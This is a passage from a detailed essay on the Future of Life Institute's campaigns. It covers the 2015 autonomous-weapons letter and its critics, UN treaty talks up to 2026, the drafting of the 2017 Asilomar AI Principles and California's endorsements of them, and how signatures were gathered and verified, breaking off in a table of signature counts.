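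The word "offensive" made the letter's proposal narrower than the Campaign's, which was a pre-emptive ban on all fully autonomous weapons. A critic who had not signed pointed out in The Conversation that the letter apparently accepted defensive autonomous weapons. In 2017 a commentator in The Cipher Brief recognised that the wording was more flexible but thought both qualifiers created problems. The Korean sentry meets the signatories' definition of an autonomous weapon because it selects and engages targets by itself in automatic mode. But it guards a border, so its owner could call it defensive, as governments do with many of their weapons.

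"Meaningful human control" is no easier to define. The Pentagon had adopted a similar phrase in 2012, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and left open what it required, as the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* observes. Walsh was fairly clear about what he would accept. He told Communications of the ACM that AI could identify targets better than people do, with humans still making the final decision to fire, and that this might prevent disasters like the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. That seems reasonable if the human has time to think, but the control is probably not very meaningful if an operator has two seconds to approve each of a machine's recommendations.

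The 2015 definition also excludes some current weapons. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have AI that takes over for the last 500 metres of the approach. If a soldier has chosen the target, the drone does not meet the definition, which requires a weapon to both select and engage its target.

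Verification may be harder still. Russell told GBH that an operator only had to "flip the switch" to put the sentry into automatic mode. An inspector would find the same camera, motors and rifle whichever way the switch was set. A treaty could still be useful. The ban on blinding lasers, which Walsh gave as a model in the press release, has no inspection system and relies on states to keep their word. But armies have much stronger reasons to want autonomous weapons than they had to want blinding lasers.

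### Ackerman's objection

The best-known criticism came from Evan Ackerman, robotics editor of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. When Human Rights Watch had earlier proposed a pre-emptive ban, he opposed it in *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*. His answer to the letter, *We should not ban ‘Killer Robots,’ and here’s why* (2015), appeared within two days of its announcement.

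Ackerman thought a ban would be futile. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots* quotes him as noting that companies want quadcopters with more endurance, more autonomy and bigger payloads, as armies do. He added that small commercial drones might already be as advanced as small military ones, and much cheaper. Nobody was going to stop research to improve them, he wrote, because "everybody wants delivery drones".

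Ackerman also thought a ban might lead to more deaths. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes this argument at length. Soldiers follow rules of engagement, which depend on such things as whether a person has a weapon, whether it is pointed at you and whether it has been fired. He argued that a robot could determine these things with existing sensors, and might in time do so better than a frightened soldier. He compared it with a self-driving car, which is worth having if even 5 percent safer than a human driver. If armed robots could similarly reduce casualties, he argued, people might be obliged to develop them.

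Russell, Tegmark and Walsh replied in the same magazine within days and again called for a ban. The letter already implies a partial reply to the objection that a ban would be futile. The signatories feared that major powers would mass-produce the weapons and that some would then leak to others. Under any treaty, a terrorist could still fit a grenade to a hobby drone, but probably couldn't build ten thousand reliable machines that find their own targets. A treaty that kept arms manufacturers out of the business could therefore do some good even if it never stopped an amateur. How much good depends on how far commercial drones close the gap with military weapons, and Ackerman's point about this has held up well.

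Ackerman's argument about casualties mostly doesn't apply to the letter. He thought the letter's most significant assumption was that robots are more likely than humans to cause *unintended* death and destruction. The signatories never say this, and their examples are of people who kill on purpose. A warlord who wants to wipe out an ethnic group will not program his weapons to follow rules of engagement. The argument does count against the Campaign's broader case, and a ban would have a real drawback if law-abiding armies would otherwise have used the machines to spare civilians. Vice's writer suggested that armies could get most of that benefit under a ban by giving human soldiers the same software to help them tell civilians from combatants.

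Ackerman also complained that the signatories blamed technology for human decisions. He wrote that people have been able to attack from a safer distance ever since somebody threw a rock. Patrick Lin, an ethicist at California Polytechnic State University, told Gizmodo that some technologies, such as nuclear weapons, can't be separated from their use, but he wasn't sure that killer robots were among them. He sympathised with a ban but found it hard to imagine one working, since "it's a short hop from innocent research to weaponization."

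Gizmodo's writer, who had signed the letter, defended it on different grounds. He thought the important words were "beyond meaningful human control", and he imagined rival systems of greater-than-human intelligence fighting faster than any person could follow. The letter describes no such scenario. As in January, people signed with different futures in mind.

Other critics were closer to military robotics. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, wrote in IEEE Spectrum that autonomous systems "might be capable of reducing civilian casualties and property damage" (Georgia Tech, 2015) and that an outright ban was premature. His claim is more modest than Ackerman's and harder to dismiss. But the signatories wanted to stop an arms race before it began, and it might be too late to do so by the time the evidence Arkin wanted was available.

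Jai Galliott, who studied military robots, had once supported the Campaign. In *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, Galliott (2015) called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless". In *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly*, Walsh (2015) replied to four of his arguments, including that no robot can really kill without human intervention and that armies already had autonomous weapons. The second argument is awkward for the signatories, who said the choice was whether to start an arms race or prevent one. If the weapons already existed, the race might already have begun, though that is no reason to welcome them.

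In October, Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, called the proposal "unrealistic and dangerous". In *Wallace defends AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) thanked him for making his arguments public and announced another joint reply with Russell and Walsh.

### A demand on states

Unlike the January letter, this one was contentious in Tilly's sense, because it called on governments to give up weapons that some of them wanted. It was also more direct than the diplomacy it was meant to influence. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* remarked that states had presented their two UN meetings as an ongoing discussion, with no binding proposal. The letter presented a ban as protection against a backlash against AI, which gave researchers who worried about such a backlash a reason to support it, though the magazine found their support striking.

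It was also new for so many AI researchers to disown a use of their own work. Tegmark told Vice's Motherboard that the people building the technology were "saying they don't want anything to do with this". Scientific American's essayist compared the letter to the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which also drew its authority from people who understood the weapons. But the Manifesto came ten years after Hiroshima, while the AI researchers hoped to act before any comparable disaster.

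Most signatories gave up little by disavowing autonomous weapons. Academics who had never meant to build them lost nothing, and no signatory promised to refuse military funding. Hassabis and 21 of his DeepMind colleagues perhaps had more at stake, because their company might one day be offered weapons work.

FLI had also gained a partner in the Campaign, which already had member organisations, a legal case and years of contact with diplomats. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition* noted that the letter echoed points the Campaign had made since 2013. FLI and its allies added a long list of people who knew how the technology worked, which the Campaign could still use in Geneva after the news coverage faded.

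### Founders, a film and a pledge

The Asilomar Principles of January 2017 included one against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. On 21 August that year, founders of robotics and AI companies published a new open letter urging the states in the CCW to act. It had 116 signatories from 26 countries, including Musk and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, according to Common Dreams' *Demanding Ban on Killer Robots* (2017). The letter repeated the phrase "third revolution in warfare" from the 2015 letter and warned of opening a Pandora's box.

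ITPro's *Elon Musk and 115 robotics experts write to the UN* criticised the new letter, likening it to a charity single that singers re-record every few years. It noted that both the text and the list of signatories were shorter, perhaps because the organisers had hurried to match the UN's schedule. A better explanation for the shorter list is that far fewer people have founded a robotics company than have worked in AI. The founders' signatures were arguably worth more, because a founder might really be offered a weapons contract. The Cipher Brief's commentator made the familiar objection that terrorists would ignore a ban, and added that a ban might stop law-abiding countries from using automation to defend themselves.

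In November 2017 FLI and Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short drama in which swarms of palm-sized drones recognise faces and kill politicians and students. It dramatises the letter's sentence about assassinations and terrorists in scenes anybody can follow, and it doesn't rely on a list of experts. But a film has to show a particular weapon doing particular things, and critics can dispute each of them. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, published a critique, and Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and their colleague Ariel Conn replied. Scharre answered them in IEEE Spectrum, where he thanked them for a "thoughtful article" and said the subject needed military professionals and lawyers as well as AI scientists. The film was also open to the charge of fear-mongering, which AI researchers had made against Musk and Hawking in 2015.

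In 2018 FLI again collected signatures, this time for a pledge. Those who signed promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Earlier signatories had told governments what to do, but these also made a commitment of their own, which partly makes up for how little open letters usually commit their signatories to do. FLI could not enforce the promise, though a company that broke it would have been expected to explain why.

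### Where the treaty talks stand

The UN talks began in 2014 and have produced no treaty. The main obstacles are political opposition and the CCW's consensus rule, which lets any one state block an agreement. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that Russia, the United States and others resisted binding rules at the CCW's review conference in December 2021, and that states sent the subject back to an expert group. The Campaign was already calling the CCW a dead end. A few months later, Russell (2022) counted 30 countries in favour of a treaty and wrote that armies were now using autonomous weapons in some conflicts.

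Hopes for a treaty were higher in 2026. In early September the CCW's member states agreed on a non-binding framework (The News International, *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026) that could have served as the basis for a treaty. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports on a forum in New York later that month, which FLI sponsored with six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former statesmen. Ministers there called for negotiations to begin in November. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution that, according to the Red Cross, called for the same thing.

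The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed to start negotiating rules. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Diplomats spent the last night arguing over a few words and finished after four o'clock on Saturday morning, 21 November.

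The result is a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the expert group may develop a text and recommend its legal status, with a binding protocol as one option. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Campaign called it a "watered-down mandate". States have now agreed to work on a text, which they did not do in 2021, but they have not agreed to make it binding, and the three opponents can still refuse.

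FLI responded by giving up on the CCW. In its *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Tegmark dismissed an "empty agreement" and urged frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere". Outside the CCW, a majority could write a treaty without the objectors, much as a group of willing states did with anti-personnel mines. But such a treaty would not be enough by the reasoning of the 2015 letter. The signatories said that an arms race follows if *any* major military power pushes ahead, and the powers most likely to do so would be outside the treaty. The treaty would have to work more slowly, by making the weapons disreputable and harder to sell.

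### What the letters can take credit for

The treaty process began before the letters. States had been meeting since 2014, and Russell had addressed them before he announced his letter, although ITPro suggested that academics in 2017 might have regarded getting the talks started as enough of a victory. It is also unclear whether the letters won over many governments. Support for a treaty rose from 30 states in Russell's count to 98 in the Campaign's, but over the same years governments saw increasingly autonomous drones used in fighting in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, which may well have persuaded more of them than the letters did.

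The 2015 letter's predictions have held up fairly well. Seven years later, Russell described the weapons as a reality. Anna Hehir, who works on military AI at FLI, says that criminals and other non-state groups can now easily buy or build some of them, although FLI has an obvious interest in that claim. Activists quoted in Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) say that drones that strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts but have not been widely deployed. The weapons have therefore not yet become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" that the letter predicted. Ackerman was right that nobody would stop them from being built, but the major powers never agreed to a ban, so nobody knows whether one would have failed for the reasons he gave.

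The letters' effects on the debate are more certain. They made it difficult for any government to claim that AI experts were indifferent to the weapons, and they gave the Campaign technical allies it could present to diplomats. The 2017 film gave FLI a name for the weapons, "Slaughterbots", which the institute was still using in its November 2026 statement.

FLI also gained standing. In 2015 it managed the signatures for a cause that other people had started. Eleven years later it was sponsoring a forum with governments and the Red Cross, and news agencies were asking its staff to comment on the outcome in Geneva. Much of that standing must be due to later policy work, but the 2015 letter gave the institute its first public role in the campaign.

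## The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017

The Asilomar Principles came out of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) second conference, in January 2017. The *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) described the two letters of 2015 as "just one step along the path" and presented the principles as the next step. In 2015 a few people had written each letter and then looked for signatories, but this time FLI asked its guests to help with the wording and vote on it before anyone signed.

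### The conference

The main conference ran from the evening of 5 January to lunchtime on 8 January, after a two-day workshop where recipients of FLI's research grants reported on their work. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), FLI's page about the event, lists Musk, Tallinn and the Open Philanthropy Project among the sponsors. Horvitz, Selman, Russell, Rossi and Tegmark were again on the organising committee.

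The page lists 157 attendees, one of them unidentified. It omits at least two panelists, including Hassabis, so attendance was probably closer to 160, more than twice that in Puerto Rico. Attendees included Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Two of the five main sessions dealt with human-level AI and superintelligence. The others covered economics, jobs, law, policy and ethics.

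FLI again discouraged participants from reporting who had said what. The blogger Scott Alexander, who said he was unqualified to attend, recorded his general impressions in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). He called the event partly a "coming-out party for AI safety research". One speaker described a postdoc who hid his interest in the subject from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly working on it too. Alexander thought the mixed programme was good tactics because researchers could tell their colleagues they were going to hear about weapons and jobs, and also hear the discussions of superintelligence without seeming to have come for them.

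### From a long list to 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes four steps:

1. The organisers read existing reports on AI, compiled a long list of views about how to manage it, and condensed the list where the views overlapped.
2. Before the conference they surveyed the people they had invited, who suggested changes and further principles. The organisers then revised the list significantly.
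3. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list. They added several principles, improved others and sometimes produced rival versions of the same one.
4. The organisers surveyed all the attendees about every version and kept the principles that at least 90% supported.

Other groups had been publishing principles over the previous year. Patrick Lin, the ethicist who had doubted that a ban on killer robots could work, said he signed because FLI was not "reinventing the wheel" (*Patrick Lin Interview*, Conn, 2017). He thought FLI had produced something like a meta-analysis of earlier proposals from Stanford, the White House and the engineering association IEEE.

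Alexander found the discussion hilarious. He considered most of the principles "generic platitudes", and he watched "a bunch of geniuses" debate them over lunch. At Alexander's table, a Harvard philosophy professor calmly led the group through the arguments. Friends at other tables told him that some people rolled their eyes and others became very emotional, and his girlfriend said that some tables "did everything short of come to blows".

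Only FLI's guests could vote on the principles. The public could comment only after publication, when the organisers had already settled the wording. FLI invited comments on a web page and promised to remove rude or irrelevant ones (Future of Life Institute, *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*).

### What the 90% rule filtered out

Under this rule, a proposal failed if more than a tenth of respondents withheld their support. FLI's account doesn't include the number of respondents or the versions that failed. If all 160 attendees answered, 17 people could block a principle, and if only half answered, nine could.

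The programme alone lists about twenty speakers who worked for technology companies or OpenAI. Together they could probably have blocked any proposal that would have seriously burdened their employers, such as requiring a licence to train large systems. There is no sign that they voted as a bloc, and the guests who most feared superintelligence could have blocked proposals too. But a rule that lets any sizeable minority block a proposal favours wording that hardly anyone objects to, which helps explain the platitudes in the principles.

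It is therefore more surprising that some of the 23 principles concern existential risk and self-improving machines. The AAAI panel had been sceptical of such scenarios in 2009, and the guests in 2017 included well-known sceptics. Either opinion had changed or the organisers had found wording that sceptics could accept. Alexander suspected the second, writing that the conference did a great job of convincing everyone that everyone else valued research on aligning AI's goals with people's, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

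### Three groups of principles

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) sorts its 23 principles into three groups. The first five, on "research issues", concern the aims, funding and culture of AI research. The next thirteen, on "ethics and values", cover safety, explanations for failures and for court decisions, designers' responsibility, human values, privacy, shared benefits, human control and weapons. The last five concern "longer-term issues". Nearly all of the 23 principles use the word "should", and only three use "must", two of them in the longer-term group.

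Principle 5, on race avoidance, reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The worry, according to Alexander's notes, is that two teams might be equally close to superintelligence, with an enormous advantage for the first to finish. A team that stopped to test its system might lose the race, so both would skip the tests, although both would be safer if both ran them.

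This principle at least identifies who has to act, which most of the others don't. It leaves open whether the teams should share results, wait for each other or let rivals inspect their work. Lin asked how anyone would get competitors to cooperate in a field he described as a "Frankenstein-stitching together" of several professions, with no licences or required training. The philosopher Susan Schneider, in *Susan Schneider Interview* (Conn, 2017), called the related principle on cooperation and trust "a nice ideal" that some organisations and governments might not follow. A more basic problem was that AI research had no formal safety standards, as Gizmodo Australia pointed out in its report on the principles, so it was hard to say what would count as cutting corners.

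Principle 18 reads, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Many of its supporters had called for a ban in July 2015. The principle mentions no ban, treaty or government, so even someone who agreed with Arkin that a ban was premature could support it.

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles but complained that the one on avoiding an arms race had no "operational form". He said in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that a race takes at least two sides, and each can blame the other while making its own weapons more accurate. Walsh told FLI that the race had already begun, with "stupid AI" that could not tell combatants from civilians. He thought the principle was out of date when FLI published it, and that governments needed to stop a race, which is harder than avoiding one.

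Under Principle 21, risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", must receive planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". The expected impact of a risk is normally its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. Lin worried that this formula gives absurd answers when the damage is large enough, however unlikely the disaster is. His example was a worldwide catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001 percent, or one in a hundred million.

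The answer depends heavily on who counts. About 7.5 billion people were alive in 2017, so if the catastrophe killed everyone, the expected number of deaths would be

7,500,000,000 × 0.00000001 = 75.

That loss is serious but hardly a global priority. If extinction would also prevent ten thousand trillion future lives, the expected loss rises to 100 million lives. Many longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, would count at least some of this loss. Principle 21 doesn't specify whether to count it or how likely the risks are, so someone who thinks the probability is zero can sign it without committing to any action on them.

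Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. This is the intelligence explosion discussed by the AAAI panel and in the 2015 research document. The principle is probably the most demanding of the 23 and the nearest to a call for regulation, but it makes nobody in particular responsible for imposing the measures. The word "designed" also leaves a gap, because engineers who use one AI system to help build the next could claim that neither was designed to improve itself, even if the improvement is just as fast. Sceptics could also accept the principle without conceding anything, because it would have no effect if such systems never exist.

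### Agreeing with a sentence but not its message

Principle 19, "capability caution", states that because there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities." Weld's first reaction was "I agree!" As a scientist, he said, he opposed unjustified assumptions about anything. But the principle bothered him because it seemed to imply "an immediate danger" that AI would soon reach superhuman general intelligence. He thought this distracted from bigger and nearer problems, such as job losses and terrorists who might program an AI system to kill people.

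Weld was right that the sentence does not say this. Someone who gives superhuman AI a one percent chance this century can accept the sentence. But people normally state a caution because they think somebody needs it, and the list contains no matching caution against assuming that progress will be fast. Readers will naturally conclude that the signatories thought underestimating AI was the more serious mistake.

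Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, signed the same principle but went well beyond it. He argued that people should assume AI will become "maximally capable", because computer scientists usually plan for the worst case, as in cryptography. This may be a sensible basis for planning, but it is a strong assumption about capabilities, and the principle is only that people should avoid strong assumptions about their limits. The signature total includes both Weld and Yampolskiy, although their views differed.

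The sentence is easy to misread, even for people who don't disagree about AI. A bilingual handout on a Shanghai Jiao Tong University website gives Chinese readers nearly the opposite advice. It translates the sentence as a warning against setting the upper limit *too high*, and says that there is no consensus on this point.

Weld had a similar reaction to principle 21. "How could I disagree?" he asked, but he was uneasy about its "implicit premise" that AI had a significant chance of posing an existential risk. He was more worried about powerful but unintelligent systems, and cited the trading firm Knight Capital, whose software lost $440 million in 45 minutes. He said many of the principles would be just as true of biotechnology or pesticides, and that applying them to AI therefore implied AI was a greater concern.

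He said he had been "a little bit torn" about signing, but thought the spirit of the principles was right and that it was important to move forward. FLI published these reservations on its website and quoted some in its introduction to the principles, so readers could see that support for the long-term principles was weaker than the list of signatories suggested.

### A name borrowed from biology

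The name "Asilomar" recalls the biologists' meeting of 1975, which the AAAI panel had also invoked when it met there in 2009. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) recounts how the 1975 meeting came about. In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his colleagues proposed inserting genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium found in the human gut. This concerned scientists and members of the public, and in January 1973 Berg organised a first conference at Asilomar on laboratory hazards. After scientists at another meeting raised further concerns that June, the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee under Berg.

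In 1974 the committee published an open letter calling for a halt to recombinant DNA research until scientists understood the hazards better. It led to the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, spent four days at Asilomar discussing how to resume the work safely. They recommended physical and biological barriers to contain the new organisms, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded.

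The biologists thus published an open letter and halted experiments before they wrote rules, whereas FLI started with principles and asked for a halt six years later. Nobody who went to Asilomar in 2017 had stopped an experiment or promised to stop one. The biologists also had a narrower problem, since they could identify which organisms might escape and which barriers might contain them. Berg later attributed their success to this focus on plausible risks that experts could handle. FLI's guests had to cover topics ranging from personal data to superintelligence.

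The most important difference may be who paid for the research. The National Institutes of Health could refuse to fund a laboratory that ignored its guidelines. Companies were already doing much of the leading work in AI, and they needed no such grants. Blue and Hogan quote Berg's 2008 warning that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for this kind of self-regulation.

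At a follow-up meeting in 2000, attended by many of the original organisers, participants concluded that the biologists' approach no longer suited the times. Commercial interests had created conflicts, and the public had not accepted scientists' assurances about genetically modified food. The Asilomar name nevertheless kept its prestige. In April 2026, more than a hundred experts met there to discuss AI and nuclear and biological security, and the conference secretariat adopted seven principles. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) does not mention FLI's earlier 23 principles.

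### Blue and Hogan's critique

Blue and Hogan's main charges against FLI are that it used the principles to promote longtermism, shut the public out, and strengthened industry's control over the rules for AI.

Some of their facts are wrong. They write that over 1,000 people attended, about six times the number on FLI's list of attendees. Another figure in circulation, just over 100, is too low but much closer. Perhaps they confused the attendees with the signatories, who included 1,200 AI and robotics researchers by one of FLI's counts. They list Meredith Whittaker among the critical scholars who were "conspicuously absent", but she is in the group photograph. Kate Crawford, whose work on AI's damage to the environment they cite, spoke there on the same panel as Altman. They also count the Distributed AI Research Institute among the absent organisations, but Timnit Gebru founded it only in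 2021.

Blue and Hogan's charge of longtermism, that the principles shift attention from existing harms to distant ones, is partly right, but 18 of the 23 principles are outside the longer-term group. Principle 12 gives people a right to "access, manage and control the data they generate", and principle 13 protects their liberty when others apply AI to personal data. Weld, who disliked the existential-risk principle, supported the one on data "very strongly". Principles 14 and 15 call for AI to benefit as many people as possible and for society to share its economic gains. The programme was also mixed. The Berkeley computer scientist Anca Dragan told FLI she liked that it was "not just" about superintelligence (*Anca Dragan Interview*, Conn, 2017), though Weld wanted a fuller discussion of near-term risks.

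Alexander's account of the conference supports the charge better. According to him, the everyday topics gave respectable cover to the afternoon on superintelligence. He approved of this, so he had no reason to invent it. FLI probably did want to make existential risk a normal subject for AI researchers. But that is not the same as promoting longtermism, because someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within thirty years can worry about it for the sake of people already alive.

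Blue and Hogan's criticism of who took part is largely right, and the correct attendance figure supports it. About 160 people chosen by FLI decided what a document about "all of humanity" would say. Alexander noted that most were Americans and Europeans, and that they realised they lacked contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers. Blue and Hogan do understate the range of participants, since the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch had speakers there. Still, none of the 23 principles mentions bias or discrimination, although researchers were already studying both, and a more varied group might well have noticed the omission.

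The third charge is too sweeping in one respect. Blue and Hogan write that the people and institutions who coordinated the event *all* had financial interests in AI, but several members of the organising committee were university professors. The principles give the charge more support. Under principle 16, humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". It doesn't specify which humans, so a company satisfies it if managers make the choice, even if the people affected have no say. The principle on data covers data people generate but, as Blue and Hogan point out, not data others collect about them. No principle specifies how people would share the benefits of AI.

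Hibbard (2017) had earlier noticed another omission that suits companies. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, he objected on 1 February 2017 that the two transparency principles were much too narrow. One applies only when a system has caused harm, and the other only to decisions in court. He argued that the actions of advanced systems would often be too complex and subtle for people to notice. He wanted openness about what the systems were for and how they worked, which a company could keep secret without breaking either principle.

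Lin objected to the shared-benefit principle because he thought it judged actions only by their consequences, which might permit serious harm to a few people if enough others gained. Principle 11 partly answers this objection by requiring respect for human dignity and rights. But the list does not rank its principles, an omission Weld also regretted, so it gives no guidance when two of them conflict.

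### Resolutions in California

Over 1,500 people had signed the principles by 31 January 2017, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017).

The main official endorsement came from California. State Assembly member Kevin Kiley introduced a resolution in April 2018 that expressed the Legislature's support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI and public policy. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors. The Assembly passed the resolution in June, and the Senate followed on 30 August by 39 votes to none (LegiScan's *CA ACR215*, 2018). The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called this a "historic" show of support but acknowledged that the principles established no enforceable policy.

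In June 2023 another member of the Assembly, Josh Hoover, introduced an almost identical resolution. CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) shows that the Assembly passed it by 74 votes to none on 14 August, and that it went to the Senate's judiciary committee nine days later but got no further. AGORA's policy database entry, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), mistakenly lists it as enacted, but California has endorsed the principles only once, in 2018.

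The Assembly did complete another resolution on the same day in August 2023. A state senator had used AI to draft it, according to Local News Matters' *California Legislature adopts AI-drafted resolution on regulating, leveraging AI use* (2023), and the Senate had already passed it. Government Technology reported that the resolution committed the state to five principles from the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Like FLI's list, the Blueprint covers safety, privacy and explanation. It also has a principle against algorithmic discrimination, but none on superintelligence or self-improving machines.

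*ACR 96* (2023), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the 2023 Asilomar resolution, raises doubts about how carefully people had read the text. It says the principles are meant to put people's wellbeing before corporate profits, but none of the principles mentions profits. It also says that the resolution "does not speak specifically to the existential threat", although the previous page reprints principle 21, which covers existential risks. No organisation had registered support or opposition.

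The analysis argues that using the principles "could help to protect Californians" when legislators make decisions about AI. But it doesn't name any law or decision the principles had guided in the five years since the Legislature adopted them as guiding values. It lists four other AI bills from 2023 without connecting any of them to the principles. California cited the principles, but there is little evidence that they influenced what it did.

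### Later lists of principles

FLI calls the principles "one of the earliest and most influential" sets of their kind. Blue and Hogan, who think the principles did harm, agree that they set the agenda for later sets, though FLI and its critics may both have reasons to think the work was important.

Many later lists resemble FLI's on general themes such as safety, privacy and human control, but this is weak evidence that FLI influenced them. Jessica Fjeld, who led a comparison of AI principles at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, named convergence around general themes as one of its main findings in the center's *Can AI be virtuous* (2020). FLI had built its own list from earlier reports. If later writers read those reports too, or thought about the same problems, they would have arrived at these themes without FLI's help.

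Unusual ideas are better evidence of influence. If a later list warned against assuming upper limits on AI, or asked for strict controls on self-improving systems, one would suspect that it drew on the Asilomar Principles. The White House's five principles contain no such unusual ideas, and neither does the California committee's summary of the 23 Asilomar principles. In both cases, the ideas that had spread were ones that many other groups also held.

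FLI has made the clearest use of the principles. The Future of Life Institute's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) introduced it to the UN's technology envoy as the creator of one of the earliest AI governance tools, with "a large network of global AI researchers". FLI made the submission in March 2023, the same month it quoted one of the principles in the pause letter.

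## How signatures were collected, checked and counted

FLI gathered signatures for all four texts in roughly the same way. It first asked people it could contact directly, put the best-known of them at the top of the published list, and let anyone else sign through a form on its website.

### Invitations first, then a public form

For the research-priorities letter and the Asilomar Principles, FLI could start by asking guests at its own conferences to sign. In 2023 it approached people individually. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), an MIT student paper that was not peer reviewed, reports that hundreds of researchers and people in industry signed at FLI's personal request weeks before publication. The letter names GPT-4, so they can hardly have signed more than two weeks before publication, unless FLI first showed them an earlier draft.

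According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI consulted a few experts on the text, and everyone else learned of the letter only when asked to sign. They could only sign the text as written or decline, whereas the guests at Asilomar had argued over the wording of the Asilomar principles.

The Future of Life Institute chose which names to put at the top of the list. It still shows 86 "prominent signatories" under the January 2015 letter, starting with Russell and the presidents of AI societies. Musk is 37th and Hawking 46th, below the heads of several industrial laboratories.

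The organisers of the autonomous-weapons letter seem to have been strict with FLI's own people when they separated researchers from "other endorsers". A copy of the letter on the left-wing news site Portside, *Autonomous Weapons*, lists Tegmark, Tallinn, Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark as other endorsers. But it also lists Dileep George there, and he co-founded the AI company Vicarious. Perhaps he chose the wrong category on the form, or whoever sorted the names didn't recognise his. Mistakes like these would make the count of researchers inaccurate.

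### Who checked the names in 2015

FLI verified the signatures on the autonomous-weapons letter, and presumably those on the January letter too, since that letter's page credits no outside help.

It is harder to find out how. The Future of Life Institute explains its checks in a box on the weapons letter's list of signatories, and the January letter's list, Future of Life Institute (2016), has the same box. It describes two levels:

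- Every published signature goes through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of FLI's "data vetting team".
- A signature counts as "verified" only if FLI has also been in direct contact with the person, or if the person has publicly declared that they signed.

The box is undated and identical on both lists. FLI may well have written it for the whole website years later, so it is weak evidence of what anyone did in 2015.

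The pace of signing also makes a careful review in 2015 hard to believe. The weapons letter had nearly 1,000 other endorsers when it was announced and, according to Tegmark, over 11,000 a day later. One volunteer spending ten seconds on each of the 10,000 new names would need almost 28 hours. FLI had several volunteers who could have split the work, but ten seconds is too short to establish who someone is.

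### The totals, with their dates

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* gives one running total for each letter. Earlier figures come from FLI's partners, the press and copies of the letters on other websites. For the pause letter, the table includes two early press counts, from Fortune (2023) and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), a much higher count from Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, and a saved copy of the letter's page on a third-party reference site, Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. For the weapons letter, it includes a total that Stop Killer Robots (2015) attributed to FLI.

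| Text | Date of the count | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-priorities letter | 11 January 2015 | over 70 | CSER |
| | Winter 2015 issue | nearly 7,000 | AI Magazine |
| | September 2026 | 11,251 | Future of Life Institute |
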